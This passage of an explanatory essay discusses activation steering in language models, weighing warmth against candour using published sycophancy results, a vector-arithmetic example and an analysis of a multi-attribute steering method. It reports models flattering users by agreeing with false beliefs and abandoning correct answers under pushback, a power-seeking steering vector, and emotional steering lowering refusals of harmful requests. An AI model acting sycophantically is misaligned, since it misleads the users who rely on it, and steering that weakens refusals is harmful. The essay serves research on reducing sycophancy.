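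Beyond a certain strength, more steering may not even strengthen the trait further. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found that a power-seeking vector had its greatest effect on Llama 2 7B at a strength of about 0.5, after which the effect shrank. In the negative direction, the effect levelled off at about −0.6. They suggest measuring this usable range for each vector and rescaling the strength, α, so that 1 and −1 mark the ends of the range.

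Shifting a model's emotional state can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a steered model needs new safety tests. Passing those tests, or tests of general ability, doesn't rule out flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues' larger warm models passed both kinds of test but still agreed with more false beliefs.

### Kind honesty and kind flattery

Someone who wants caring AI could reply that these experiments made models friendlier, whereas care also includes candour. A person who cares about a friend with chest pains tells them to see a doctor. Claude showed this candour in Anthropic's test when it thanked the user for sharing and then said it needed to be direct. The "loving" vector had risen just before the reply.

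A comparison of Claude before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also supports this view. In the test prompt, a user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI understood them. The earlier version expressed concern but talked about maintaining "our special connection", while the later one plainly called the isolation a warning sign. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both versions, but activity moved away from "elated" and towards "weary" and "gloomy" in the later one. Although this is only one prompt, it suggests that a model can become more candid without becoming less loving.

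If that is right, the problem lies in the examples. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for warmth and one for candour:

| Reply | Warmth | Candour |
|---|---|---|
| Kind flattery | 4 | 0 |
| Blunt honesty | 0 | 3 |
| Kind honesty | 4 | 3 |

If the warm examples are mostly flattering and the cold ones mostly blunt, subtracting cold from warm gives (4, 0) − (0, 3) = (4, −3), where the first number is warmth and the second is candour. Adding that vector makes the model warmer and less candid. Subtracting kind flattery from kind honesty gives (4, 3) − (4, 0) = (0, 3), which adds candour without changing warmth. To raise both, the researchers would have to subtract an equal mix of flattery and bluntness from kind honesty, which gives (4, 3) − (2, 1.5) = (2, 1.5). Real activations may not combine this simply.

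Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but leave open whether this would work. Anthropic also recommends aiming for the emotional profile of a trusted advisor.

Candour may also have separate parts inside a model, such as factual accuracy and resistance to pressure from users. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering Gemma-3 towards truthfulness made its answers more accurate but hardly stopped it from abandoning correct answers when users objected. Steering against sycophancy stopped much of this, with little effect on accuracy. Pairs of replies that differ only in factual correctness might therefore produce a more accurate model that still abandons correct answers under pressure.

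Models can also represent flattery about facts separately from flattery about opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.84 between the directions for the two kinds in Gemma, but −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, a vector for one kind had much less effect on the other. A contrast set for candour would need examples of both kinds, and of users pushing back.

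More encouragingly, a model can stop agreeing with false claims without becoming contrary. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering changed how often models agreed with users who were wrong but barely changed how often they agreed with users who were right.

Better training examples would still depend on someone's judgement about which truths a caring reply should volunteer. For example, a widow who asks how to word a death notice doesn't need to hear that an earlier scan might have saved her husband. Labelling a reply that mentions this as "kind honesty" would teach the model to volunteer painful facts that don't help the user, which is worse than flattery.

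### Adding warmth while removing sycophancy

No published study seems to have added a warmth vector and an honesty vector together. Ogasawara and colleagues came closest by adding warmth to Llama 2 7B while subtracting sycophancy.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Warmth added | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Sycophancy subtracted | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, ordinary vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
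| Both, separated vectors | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, separated vectors set to target values | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Adding warmth didn't increase sycophancy, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. But it raised warmth by only 4.5 points, and the model was already very sycophantic. Subtracting sycophancy removed more than half of the warmth. Even the best combination of the two left the model much less warm than it was without steering, so the experiment shows a better compromise between warmth and low sycophancy, but not that a model can have both.

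The separation method describes each activation by its coordinates along the trait vectors, changes one coordinate, and converts the result back. This is meant to stop one trait from dragging the other along. But for steering that pushes by a fixed amount, the conversion makes no difference. Let *U* be the matrix whose columns are the trait vectors, *z* the activation's coordinates along them, and *r* the part of the activation that they don't cover. The activation is then *x* = *r* + *Uz*, and raising coordinate *j* by *a* gives

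$$x' = r + U(z + a\,e_j) = x + a\,u_j$$

where *e*ⱼ has a 1 in position *j* and zeros elsewhere, and *u*ⱼ is the original vector for that trait. This is ordinary steering. The improvement in warmth from 30 to 42 must therefore come from something else, perhaps from different step sizes. Separation does matter when the code sets a coordinate to a target value, because overlapping vectors would otherwise change each other's readings, but that version scored only one point higher.

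The warmth examples were synthetic, and the model dates from 2023. A more direct test would be to build one vector by contrasting examples of kind honesty with examples of both flattery and bluntness, then add it to a current model. That model would then answer Ibrahim and colleagues' questions from sad users with false beliefs.
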